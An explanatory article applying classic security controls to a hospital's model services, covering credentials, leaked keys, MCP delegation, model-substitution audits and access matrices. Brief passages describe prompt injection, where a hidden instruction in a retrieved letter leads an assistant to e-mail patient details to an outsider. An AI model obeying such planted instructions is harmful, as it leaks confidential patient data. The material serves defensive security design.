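# Classic security controls for deployed machine-learning services

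## The parts of a model service and the controls it inherits

A model service is a trained machine-learning model that runs on servers and answers requests over a network, together with the software around it. Like every networked program, it has assets that need protection, such as accounts, stored files and the machines. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learning components, adds five more: training data, the data that callers submit, prompts, telemetry (records of how people use the system) and the models. Each of them needs confidentiality (only authorised people can read it), integrity (only authorised people can change it) and availability (it works when people need it).

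Most of the tools for meeting these requirements are older than the models. In the 1970s, designers of operating systems and databases had to control who could open a file, where its contents could go afterwards, what a stranger could deduce from published totals, and what a thief would gain from a stolen tape. Operators of model services still rely on methods from that work. Some carry over almost unchanged, but others fit badly because a trained model differs from both a file and an ordinary program in ways that affect security.

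### A hospital's model service

A hospital group might run two models. One is a classifier that takes 20 numbers about a patient who is about to be discharged, such as age, length of stay and laboratory values, and returns the probability that the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. The other is an assistant built on a large language model that the group fine-tuned (trained further) on its own clinical notes. The assistant can fetch documents from the group's files and add them to its input (retrieval), and it can send e-mail. The service's users are clinicians, billing clerks, a research partner at another institution, and software agents, which are programs that call models and act on the answers without a person approving each step. A cloud company hosts the whole service.

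Such a set-up is common. ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department, found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI, such as models of readmission risk, in their electronic record systems in 2024. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) puts the figure for generative AI that year at 31.5% of 2,174 surveyed hospitals. Both figures are two years old and probably too low now.

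The classifier can be very simple. Readmission models have mostly been logistic regressions on a small number of clinical variables, as *Comparison of machine-learning and logistic regression models* notes. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, tested one against two more elaborate methods at a hospital in Taiwan. They measured how often each model ranks a patient who returned above one who did not, and the logistic regression scored 0.806, against 0.816 for the random forest that they chose. So let the hospital's classifier be a logistic regression too. It computes

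p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀.

Here x₁ to x₂₀ are the patient's numbers, and the 20 weights w and the constant b are the model's parameters, the values learned in training. The whole model consists of these 21 parameters, whereas the assistant has billions.

The provider is the organisation that runs a model, a customer is anyone who builds on the model or pays for it, and the caller is the person or program that sends a given request. One organisation can hold two of these roles. For example, the hospital group is the provider for its clinicians and a customer of the cloud company.

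### The path of one request

When a clinician asks the assistant to draft a discharge letter and e-mail it to the patient's family doctor, the request first reaches a gateway, the program at the service's network entrance, which the hospital's IT department controls. The gateway checks the clinician's credentials, enforces quotas, logs the call and passes it on. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models: teams are separated only at the gateway, by keys and quotas, and share the running models behind it, so that each can use capacity the others leave idle. The University of Minnesota runs a gateway of this kind, with team keys, budgets and internal billing.

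The next part is prompt assembly. The hospital's application developers write the code that builds the prompt, the text that the model will process. This code combines the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt), the clinician's request, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. It also performs retrieval, searching the document store and adding what it finds to the prompt, such as the patient's last three notes and a referral letter. The hospital controls the store and its permissions, but outside doctors, insurers and patients wrote some of the documents. For that reason, *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts third-party content sources as a separate party to any model service.

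The finished prompt then goes to the cloud company's inference engine, the software that runs the model. *BlockJack* (2026) describes an engine in which a scheduler picks requests from a queue, by default in order of arrival, and hands them to workers. The workers run the model on graphics processors and combine many requests into one batch to keep the processors busy. *FailSafe* (2025) explains that the engine handles each request in two phases, first processing the whole prompt in one pass and then producing the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The engine keeps intermediate results from both phases in memory, in a store called the prefix cache. If a later prompt opens with the same words, the engine can reuse the results for that opening and start answering sooner.

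The cloud company controls everything about the engine, but it may not distinguish between the hospital's callers as the hospital does. A host can keep the caches of different customer accounts apart, but *Where the Savings Go* (2026) points out that this does not separate teams, end users or sessions within one account, which may also need isolation from each other. If the hospital forwards every request under a single account, the engine cannot distinguish a clinician from a billing clerk. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends that each request carry a token naming the tenant (one of the parties that share the system), and that the model, the retriever and the cache each check the token before serving data. This would help the hospital only if the token named the caller's group, because the account already identifies the hospital.

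The engine returns text to the hospital's application. Most of it goes to the clinician's screen, but part of it may be a tool call, such as a line in an agreed format that gives an e-mail's address and body. The application code reads that line and sends the e-mail with the hospital's mail credentials. The model only writes text, so the developers decide which tools exist and what the code checks before acting on a call. Once the e-mail has been sent, the recipient controls it. The tool's result can go back into the prompt, and the loop starts again.

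A request to the classifier takes a shorter route, through the gateway to the engine, which returns a single number. It involves no prompt, retrieved documents or tools, so the classifier is much easier to secure than the other model.

### Who answers for which part

After a leak, each organisation along this path can blame the next. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)'s *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) describes a case similar to the hospital's, in which an attacker uses prompt injection (instructions hidden in content that a model reads) to make a chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. The framework holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it, and the cloud platform for isolating tenants to contain the damage. The application developer is accountable for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot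 away from the data. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot could reach, and responding to the incident. The hospital group is both developer and deploying organisation, and because it fine-tuned the assistant, it arguably takes on part of the model provider's accountability too.

Under the framework, each component should have exactly one accountable party. But for a managed platform, which is roughly what the hospital rents, the framework's matrix marks the customer's part of the information, application and platform layers as "shared". The hospital still has to record who is accountable for each component in those layers. Microsoft, itself a host, uses a coarser division into platform, application and usage layers, and divides responsibility between host and customer according to the type of deployment.

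Some protections require the provider's cooperation, whatever responsibilities the contract assigns to the customer. Zhou and colleagues examined cryptographic and hardware mechanisms that protect a customer's data from the provider, and found none that a customer could adopt without that cooperation. The hospital should therefore ask for them before it signs.

### Four families of control, and what lies under them

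In 1979 Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, divided the internal safeguards of a computer system into four kinds, each of which answers a different threat:

- **Access control** answers the threat that someone reads, changes or deletes an object without permission. Jones may read file Y and write to file X, and cannot touch file Z.
- **Flow control** answers the threat that information travels on after a permitted read. Smith has no access to a file, so he gets Jones, who does, to make him a copy.
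- **Inference control** answers the threat that a questioner deduces a confidential value from summaries that he is allowed to have.
- **Cryptographic control**, or encryption, answers the threat that data falls into the wrong hands in storage or on the wire. Jones gets hold of the file, and its contents mean nothing to him.

They concluded that "No one of them can solve the problems handled by the other three." Access control regulates access to an object but not what an authorised reader does with its contents. Flow control can track the contents, but it must allow an exception whenever someone has to publish a result derived from secret data. Inference control handles that case but does not protect a stolen disk. Encryption makes the disk useless to a thief, but a program must usually decrypt the data before it can work on them, and the decrypted data again depend on access and flow control.

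The families are still used for models. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has drafted guidance on applying its general catalogue of security controls to predictive AI. The draft extends least privilege, the rule that everyone gets only the access their task requires, from users to services, models and pipelines. Its candidate controls include access enforcement, protection of stored information, output filtering and differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's record changes the probability of any output only slightly. The draft would be useful for the hospital's classifier. Guidance for the assistant is not yet available, and the project's October 2026 page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still lists assistants and agents among its proposed use cases.

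Authentication, which establishes who or what is at the other end of a connection, is not one of the four. Denning and Denning place it at the interface between the users and the system, and treat it as the first of three assumptions on which access control rests. The system must identify its users correctly, or one user can obtain another's rights. The second assumption is that outsiders cannot bypass the system by stealing tapes or tapping wires, a threat that encryption addresses. The third is that the information specifying who may do what is protected, so that no user's program can write to the memory that holds its own privileges.

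*Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* (Lampson, 1990) describes the same dependence as a sequence of steps. A reference monitor, which guards a resource, first uses authentication to identify who is requesting an operation, then uses authorisation to determine whether that requester is trusted to perform it. It allows or cancels the operation and records the event either way. The hospital's gateway does this for each call to a model. If it mistakes a billing clerk for a clinician, every later check will give the clerk a clinician's permissions, even if the checks work correctly.

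Inference control was developed for statistical databases, which hold individual records but let users query only for summaries. A census bureau has to publish totals without revealing individual records, and a medical information system has to produce health statistics without releasing data about any one patient. Strict flow control would forbid both, since a total computed from secret records would itself be secret. Database designers therefore exempt summaries from the flow rules and use inference control to stop users from deducing individual records from them.

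Working backwards from a system's answers to the confidential records behind them can be easy. In an example from Denning and Denning, a questioner asks a medical database how many patients are male, aged 45 to 50 and married with two children, hold a Harvard law degree and work as a bank vice-president. The answer is 1. The questioner knows that a man called Fenwick fits the description, so he asks again and adds "took drugs for depression". The new answer, 1 or 0, reveals whether Fenwick did. Refusing to answer questions about very small groups does not prevent this, because a questioner can pad the group with other people and subtract them afterwards. Denning and Denning did not expect any design to stop all such deductions, and set the goal of making them take more effort than they are worth. The readmission classifier is much like that database, because the hospital computed it from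 confidential records and intends it to give out answers.

### Where the controls meet a model

Applied to the hospital's service, the four families and the authentication beneath them line up with its assets as follows.

| Asset | Threat | Control family | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two models' network endpoints | An outsider calls a model with a stolen key | Authentication and access control | A key identifies an account, which may stand for many people and agents |
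| Documents in the retrieval store | A billing clerk gets clinical notes through the assistant | Access control | The assistant may search with its own permissions instead of the clerk's |
| Clinical notes used for fine-tuning | A caller gets the assistant to repeat a patient's note | Access control | The parameters contain no separate record to which a permission could apply |
| Patient details in a prompt | A hidden instruction in a retrieved letter makes the assistant e-mail them to an outsider | Flow control | Every part of the prompt can shape every part of the answer |
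| Other callers' prompts | A caller times the engine's responses to learn what someone else asked | Flow control | The shared cache that speeds up the engine also causes the leak |
| Patients in the classifier's training data | A questioner works out whether a given person's record was used (membership inference) | Inference control | Each single answer is one that the questioner may have |
| The classifier's parameters | A caller reconstructs the model from its answers (model extraction) | Inference control | Precise answers are useful to clinicians and to the thief |
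| Data and models on the cloud company's machines | An intruder or an employee copies a disk or the memory | Encryption | The engine normally needs the data in the clear to compute on them |

Most of the gaps in the last column come from three properties of models.

**Training merges records into shared parameters.** The controls of 1979 protect objects such as a file, a record or a segment of memory. Before training, each discharge is a row in a table, and the hospital can forbid a clerk to read it. After training, the model consists of 21 numbers, each of which depends on all the rows. No part of the model belongs to one patient, so the hospital cannot restrict access to one patient's part or delete it if the patient withdraws consent. The model still holds information from the records, however. Zhou and colleagues cite work that extracted personally identifiable information from fine-tuned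 language models. They judge fine-tuning data to be at greater risk than the much larger body of text on which a model first trains, because fine-tuning sets are small and heavily duplicated. The hospital's clinical notes are fine-tuning data of this kind.

Denning and Denning discuss how simple flow controls become hard to use when they assume that any input of a program can affect any output. Each output must then be treated as at least as secret as the most secret input, and soon everything is secret. In ordinary programs, designers could avoid this by tracing how information moves through individual statements. A tax program could then be allowed to keep a customer's address but not the customer's income. A language model has no such statements to trace. Its attention layers let the tokens of a request interact, and each new token depends on those before it. A given word of the prompt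 may not change the answer, but nobody can rule that out by inspecting the program. If a prompt contains both a confidential note and a public leaflet on visiting hours, a cautious flow control has to treat an answer about visiting hours as confidential.

**Instructions and data arrive in one stream.** The developers' system prompt, the clinician's request and the retrieved referral letter should carry decreasing authority, but the model receives them all as tokens in a single sequence. Of the five trust boundaries Zhou and colleagues draw through a model service, the boundary between these inputs is the only one for which they find no enforcement point in current models. The single sequence also breaks the assumption that users can't reach privilege information. If the developers write into the system prompt that billing clerks may not see psychiatric notes, that rule sits in the same sequence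 as whatever the clerk types, and whether it holds depends on how the model weighs one piece of text against another. The classifier does not have this weakness because its inputs are 20 numbers, none of which can act as a command. A forged referral letter can at worst put a false value into one of the 20 fields.

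## Authenticating callers, software agents and the model itself

The hospital's gateway cannot apply any permission until it has identified the sender of a request. Lampson called the possible senders principals, and included both people and computer systems. The hospital's principals include clinicians, the record system that requests a score from the classifier at each discharge, and the agent that drafts letters. The cloud company's engine is also a principal. The hospital sends it patient data and acts on its answers, so the hospital has reason to verify the engine's identity too.

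### Choosing and managing credentials

A caller presents a credential to prove its identity. Four kinds are common on model services, and they differ mainly in what a thief gains by stealing one. Two of the four rely on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, or on the platform that runs the calling program.

| Credential | How it works | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The caller sends the same long random string with every request | Everything the key permits, from any computer, until someone revokes it |
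| Short-lived token | The caller signs in and receives a signed string that soon expires | The token's access until it expires, and only at the service it names, if it names one |
| Mutual TLS | Caller and server each prove that they hold a private key, without sending it | Nothing from logs or intercepted traffic; a copied private key works until its certificate expires or the operator revokes it |
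| Workload identity | The platform that runs a program vouches for it and issues it short-lived credentials | No key to find in the source code; an intruder inside the program can act as that program |

The API key is the weakest of these methods, but it is popular because a developer can simply paste it into a program. The hospital can use a stronger method for almost every caller. Clinicians can sign in through the staff directory and receive short-lived tokens. The record system and the agents run on machines the hospital manages, so they can use workload identity. The research partner runs its own machines and can hold a certificate for mutual TLS.

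The next step is to bind each credential to one person or one program. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends a unique token for every application, with only the privileges it needs. If three applications share a key, the hospital cannot tell from the log which of them sent a request, and it cannot cut one off without stopping the other two.

Then the hospital limits what each credential can do and for how long. The partner's certificate should work for the classifier but not the assistant, have a daily cap, and expire when the research contract does. Short token lifetimes offer less protection than they appear to, because a caller often also receives a refresh token, which it can use to obtain new tokens without signing in again. The refresh token lasts much longer, so it is more useful to a thief.

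Before it needs to revoke a credential, the hospital must have a list of who holds which credential and know how quickly a cancellation takes effect. Many gateways check a token's signature without asking the issuer whether the token is still valid. A revoked token then keeps working until it expires, so the delay can be as long as the token's lifetime. After a leak, the hospital should revoke the credential, issue a new one, and review the log for the period between the leak and the revocation. Deleting a leaked key from a source file does not help, because the file's version history still contains it.

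### Stolen keys and open servers

Keys leak mostly through carelessness. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 secrets for AI services leaked in public code on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than the year before, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese provider DeepSeek. According to daily.dev's summary of the same research, 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026. In July 2025 Krebs on Security reported that an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency, who had access to sensitive Social Security databases, had leaked an API key for the model developer xAI.

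Thieves can use a key themselves or sell access to it. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a relay market that resells access to American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk. HackingPassion reports that one marketplace offered more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60% below list price. The victim may notice an unexpected bill, an exhausted quota, or calls to models that no one on the team uses. A gateway is a more valuable target than any single program because it stores keys for many services. *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that decoy gateways run by the security company Wiz recorded attempts to steal these keys.

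Other operators leave out authentication altogether. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the scanning company Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. An exposed server is not necessarily vulnerable, since it may still require a login. But *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) describes a separate scan of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, in which only 2% had a login at the web level.

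Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machine, requires no login and by default accepts connections only from the same computer. If someone opens the port to the internet, for instance so that a colleague can use the model, everyone else can use it too. On 10 November 2026 the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 such servers, and 4,209 of them (54.8%) had traces left by strangers, according to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* gives a larger count, but it isn't comparable because those hosts accumulated over 293 days of scanning, and 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity.

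Intruders value these servers because nobody measures their use or knows who is using them. Sysdig documents an intruder who found an open Ollama server, confirmed that it would respond, and used it to support an attack tool. An operator who leaves a server open has little time to correct the mistake. Lenhard's company put 14 decoy model servers online in October 2026, and the first malicious request arrived within five hours. About three quarters of the 426,832 requests in the first four weeks were only for inventory information, such as model lists and version numbers. On a real server, the sign of intrusion to look for is a listed model that nobody at the hospital installed.

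### An agent acting for a clinician

The hospital's assistant uses tools, such as a server that releases clinical notes. When an agent prepares a discharge letter for a clinician, the notes server must identify the person it is releasing the notes for. If the agent signs in under its own account, the server has no record of the clinician, and the agent needs enough access to serve everyone. If the clinician gives the agent their password, the agent can do whatever the clinician can, and the log does not show which of them acted. With delegation, the clinician authorises the agent to hold a separate token, which can record both identities and limit the agent to the task.

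The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, specifies how to obtain such a token. It builds on OAuth, a framework that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the 28 July revision, defines the exchange as follows.

1. The agent's client, the part of it that talks to tools, calls the notes server without a token. The server refuses with error 401. Its reply leads the client to the authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, and can list the scopes (permissions) that the request needs.
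2. The client records the authorisation server's identifier and sends the clinician's browser there. The request names the notes server as the resource, lists the scopes and includes a hash of a random secret.
3. The clinician signs in and approves. The authorisation server returns a one-time code, normally with its own identifier. The client compares this with the identifier it recorded, and stops if they differ.
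4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It names the notes server again and sends the secret behind the hash, which proves that the same program began the exchange.
5. The client attaches the token to every request. The notes server must check that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for the notes server in particular.

The protocol leaves the contents of the token to the authorisation server. In the usual format, the hospital's token would have the clinician as its subject, the agent as its client, the notes server as its audience, "read notes" as its scope, and an expiry time perhaps 15 minutes away. The log can then show that this agent read a note for this clinician.

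The audience field stops one tool from using a token at another. Suppose the agent also calls an outside vendor's scheduling tool, and an attacker has taken over the vendor's server. Each call gives the attacker a token. If the notes server accepted any token with the clinician's name on it, the attacker could use that token to read clinical notes. With audience checks, the notes server rejects the token because its audience field names the scheduling tool. MCP also forbids a server from passing on a token it receives, so the notes server needs a different one to query the laboratory database. The audience field does not help when an attacker steals a token for the notes server and uses it there, or when a prompt injection misleads an agent that holds a valid token. In the second case, the permissions on each tool have to limit the damage.

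The identifier check in step 3 guards against a different attack. An MCP client deals with many tool servers, which may have different authorisation servers. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* explains that an attacker can benefit from making the client attribute a response to the wrong authorisation server. The client might then send a code from the hospital's authorisation server to the attacker's. For a similar reason, the Model Context Protocol (2026) now requires clients to store their credentials separately for each issuer and never to use one issuer's credentials with another.

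Authorisation is optional in MCP, so compliance does not guarantee that a tool checks its callers' authorisation. Tools that run as local programs take their credentials from the environment instead, and developers often write these into configuration files. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files. Authorisation servers "should" return their identifier but need not, and a client may proceed without it if the server never advertised that it would send one. Audience checks are mandatory for anyone who implements authorisation, but according to WorkOS (2026), implementers still widely omit them. The hospital can test for this by sending each tool a valid token issued for another tool. The tool should reject it with a 401 error.

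*MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes a June 2026 extension that lets an organisation's own sign-in system grant access to every approved server. This may suit the hospital better than individual approvals, because the IT department would decide which tools the agents can reach and could withdraw access in one place.

### One person with many accounts

A valid credential proves control of an account but not that two accounts belong to different people, so someone with several accounts can get around any limit that the gateway applies to each account. If the hospital allows each member of the research partner's staff 500 classifier queries a day, one researcher with 40 accounts can send 20,000 with valid logins and without exceeding the limit on any account. Distillation campaigns, which train a model on a competitor's answers, can get around quotas in the same way.

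A reseller's hundreds of customers can also look like one busy account to the model's provider. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Eleven of them ran on open-source software that manages a stock of keys and redistributes access.

Query limits work better when they are attached to something harder to duplicate than an account, such as an employment record, a contract or a payment card. The hospital can limit each of its own employees because its personnel office knows who they are and each needs only one account. It does not know the partner's staff, so it should cap the partner institution as a whole, however many accounts the partner opens. It should also count an agent's queries against the quota of the person it acts for, or someone with ten agents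 will get ten quotas. A public service has no personnel records to rely on, but it can group accounts that share payment details, devices or patterns of questions. This makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. Operators should watch for a rising total of queries while every account stays just below its limit.

### The model behind the host

When the hospital's software connects to the cloud company, TLS checks a certificate that ties the company's domain name to a public key. The hospital then knows which host it has reached, but not which model the host is running. Lampson noted in 1990 that authenticating a system may require checking whatever implements it. He also thought managers should be able to confirm that today's software is the same as yesterday's. He suspected that nobody demanded this because vendors didn't offer it. Customers of model services today mostly lack a similar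 way to confirm that the model hasn't changed.

A provider or reseller can save money by answering with a smaller model, or with a quantised one, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits. The consequences can be serious in medicine. Zhang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on MedQA, a medical benchmark. The model answered 83.82% of questions correctly through Google's own interface, but about 37% through each of three shadow APIs. Of 24 shadow endpoints, 11 failed a test of the model's identity.

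Zhou and colleagues define the property at stake, service integrity, by two conditions that must hold for every request x in the customer's workload:

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε and c(x) = π(τ(x)).

M(x) is the distribution of answers the contracted model would give under the published settings, and S(x) is the distribution the service actually gives. D is a distance measure the parties agree on, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. In the billing condition, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually consumed, π is the published price formula and c(x) is the bill. A further condition is that the files a service loads must not run any code beyond the declared computation. A customer cannot detect a breach of either equation from a single answer, because the right model could have produced almost any answer by chance.

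The best-known audit, *Model Equality Testing*, dates from mid-2024. As Zhou and colleagues summarise it, the audit covered nine commercial providers serving four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 of 31 endpoints deviated from the weights Meta had released. The providers and models have changed since then. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October 2026 and found that 92 matched the advertised model. Of the other four, one was probably the right model with its reasoning turned off, and two remained unresolved.

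The fourth was selling Google's Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick, as its billing showed. It billed three test messages as 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same counts as at providers openly selling Gemma 4, whereas Maverick splits those messages into 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. The endpoint disappeared from the marketplace within a week.

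The two audits measured different things, so these results do not show that providers became more honest after 2024. The older audit tested whether an endpoint's answers had the same distribution as those of the reference weights. Parikh identified which of 94 known models an endpoint's answers most resembled. Deviations are still common by the older audit's stricter standard. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same open model. Parikh also compared each endpoint with others offering the same model and found 22 that differed, but 18 of those still matched the advertised model. Many deviations probably come from settings, such as numerical precision or reasoning mode, rather than a swapped model.

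### Three ways to verify a model

| Method | Who can use it | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | A customer alone, with reference answers from the claimed model | A few cents per endpoint | Honest changes of settings look like fraud, and a provider can cheat on recognisable tests |
| Activation commitment | A customer or auditor, if the provider cooperates | About 1% extra computation in the cheapest scheme | The evidence is statistical |
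| Zero-knowledge proof | Anyone can check it, if the provider generates it | Heavy computation for the provider, seconds or less for the checker | The proof covers whichever weights the provider committed to |

**Statistical tests** compare two piles of answers. The 2024 audit used the maximum mean discrepancy, which in its squared form is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are answers from the service, y and y′ are answers from the reference weights, k measures how similar two texts are, and E is an average. If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero. With about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of distortions.

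Parikh's method is simpler. He asked each model 96 questions such as "Name a bird", allowed a one-word answer, and counted how often each answer came up. Forty answers were enough to identify the right model among 94 in 92.5% of cases, and the whole audit cost $7.20.

Both methods can give wrong results. Parikh cites a finding from *AgentProv* (2026) that when an honest provider adds a system prompt, two leading tests wrongly reject the model 67% and 53% of the time. Making a test more tolerant weakens it against a provider that cheats on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes an alternative, reports that earlier tests that tolerated the same range of honest settings had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider may also recognise the test questions and send only those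 to the real model, so the hospital should use prompts that resemble its ordinary traffic.

**Activation commitments** are compact fingerprints of a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The provider publishes the fingerprint with the answer. In TOPLOC, one of the schemes that Zhou and colleagues review, a verifier can use the fingerprint to detect a change of model, prompt or precision, and small numerical differences between machines do not affect the check. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reduces the extra work to 0.97% of one pass through the model for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier, who does not have to rerun the whole model.

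**Zero-knowledge proofs** replace statistical evidence with cryptography. The provider first commits to its weights by publishing a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, it rewrites the model's computation as equations over a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime, and proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy them all. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, where every entry in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a procedure called sumcheck, which checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n steps. At each step, the verifier picks a random number and the provider must give a reply consistent with its earlier ones. If the claimed sum is wrong, the provider will almost certainly fail.

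Until recently these proofs were far too slow. zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. That estimate assumes a new proof for every token, whereas newer systems prove a whole answer at once. Xia and colleagues list one such system, from the vendor Attestable, that handles the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 53 tokens per second on a single graphics processor, which is fast enough for a clinician reading along. That speed is for one request at a time, though, and hosting companies keep their prices down by processing many requests together.

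A valid proof does not show that the committed weights are the ones in the contract. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) cites an attack that exploits this gap using weights that take almost no work to compute. The customer has to get the correct fingerprint from someone other than the host, ideally the model's developer.

The hospital needs none of these methods for the classifier, because it has the 21 parameters and can check any score by recomputing it on a laptop. The assistant is harder to check, because no public collection of profiles includes a model the hospital fine-tuned itself. If the hospital has a copy of the weights, it can run them on its own hardware to produce reference answers. Otherwise it can record answers on the day it accepts the service and repeat the test every month, which would reveal a later change but not a substitution on the first day. None of these checks verifies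 the bill for hidden reasoning tokens. A scheme called CoIn checks the token counts, with a detection rate of up to 94.7%, but like commitments, proofs and hardware attestation, it works only if the provider agrees to take part.

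## Controlling access to endpoints, documents and tools

Once the gateway has identified a caller, the hospital has to decide what that caller may do. Access control describes each request by its subject (the caller), its object (what the caller wants to use) and its operation (what the caller wants to do with the object). For example, a billing clerk (subject) may want to search (operation) the retrieval index (object). The access matrix, which goes back to Lampson's *Protection* (1971), has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the permitted operations.

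A reference monitor enforces the access matrix. The NIST control reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25* requires the monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to test completely. A language model can't serve as the monitor because its prompt mixes rules with other people's text and nobody can completely test billions of parameters. The access check has to run in ordinary code outside the model.

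Two principles from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) help in filling in the access matrix. The first is to deny access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a system usually locks out someone who should have access, and that person complains. In a system that permits everything except what a rule forbids, a mistake lets in someone who should not have access, and nobody may notice. The second principle, least privilege, is to give each user and program only the access it needs. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs that investigators must examine after a misuse.

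### An access matrix for the hospital

In the matrix below, a dash means no access.

| Object | Clinician | Billing clerk | Research partner | Letter-drafting agent | Model engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, approved version | Run | – | Run | – | Run |
| Assistant, approved version | Run | Run | – | Run | Run |
| Old and trial versions | – | – | – | – | Run on test data |
| Classifier's probabilities | Read in full | – | Read rounded | – | Read in full |
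| Assistant's token probabilities | – | – | – | – | Read |
| Fine-tuning | – | – | – | – | Start, if a second person approves |
| Adapters (small sets of added weights that customise a model) | – | – | – | – | Create and test |
| Retrieval index | Search own patients' notes | Search billing documents | – | Search as its clinician | Rebuild |
| Conversation logs | Read own | Read own | – | – | – |
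| Notes tool | Read own patients' notes | – | – | Read one patient's notes | – |
| E-mail tool | Send | Send | – | Send to the patient's family doctor | – |
| Weights | – | – | – | – | – |

Several of these objects had no counterpart in the systems of the 1970s. The same request to a model can return a word, a rounded number or the exact probability of every candidate token. These outputs reveal different amounts to the caller, so the matrix lists the detail of the output separately from permission to run the model. Model versions need their own row because a caller who can choose a version by name can go back to one with a known flaw.

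Permission to fine-tune a model amounts to write access to it. Zhou and colleagues list customers who upload training data among their classes of attacker, because such data can remove a model's safety training or implant new behaviour. RAND therefore recommends limiting who may start or change training. Conversation logs are easy to overlook, but they are as confidential as the notes because they contain whatever clinicians typed and whatever the assistant retrieved. Engineers often ask for these logs to fix bugs. The hospital can give them invented conversations instead, and let a privacy officer open real ones when there is a complaint to investigate.

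No single program can enforce the whole table. The gateway controls who can run the models. The document store and tool servers control access to their own contents, and the cloud company's administration console controls access to fine-tuning, adapters and weights. If the engine accepts requests that bypass the gateway, the monitor is no longer always invoked. The hospital can test for this by checking that a direct call to the engine from an ordinary office computer fails.

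### Who may read the weights

No person in the matrix may read the weights, because nobody's daily work requires it. Some programs do need access. The engine has to load the weights, a fine-tuning job has to read them and write a new version, and the hospital's own check on its host may need a reference copy. An engineer can start these programs without being able to download the weights.

The restriction is strict because no other control applies to a copy. Someone who copies the assistant's weights can run it without quotas, filters or logs, even after the hospital closes their account. The weights may also contain text from clinical notes. Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, warns that organisations may guard a model less closely than the records it learned from. The hospital should protect the weights at least as well as the notes it used for fine-tuning.

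Exporting the weights, for example to change hosts, should require approval from two people. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this to a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. RAND adds that the operator should track and destroy discarded hardware, since someone might recover weights from it.

The classifier's 21 parameters fit in an e-mail, and the hospital might reasonably publish them so that other researchers can examine the model. But anyone could then use them to compute exact probabilities, so rounding the partner's results would be pointless.

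### Searching only what the caller may read

Database designers had a neat solution for restricted searches by the 1970s. In the systems that Denning and Denning describe, a user could not run arbitrary programs, only submit a condition C for the wanted records, such as

C = FEMALE AND PROFESSOR OR (SALARY ≥ $20K).

The system looked up a second condition, R, containing the restrictions on that user, and ran the query as C AND R, so the answer stayed within R whatever the user wrote in C. This works only if the system treats C as one unit. If a programmer pasted "AND R" onto the end of the line above, R would restrict only the salary clause, and the user could see the records of all female professors.

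In the hospital's assistant, C is a search by meaning. Indexing software cuts each document into chunks and turns every chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It does the same with the question and returns the k chunks whose vectors are nearest. Adding R gives

results = the k nearest chunks among { d : R(u, d) },

where R(u, d) is true if user u may read chunk d. For a clinical note, R needs two parts: u's role must be on the document's list of permitted roles, and u must be assigned to the patient.

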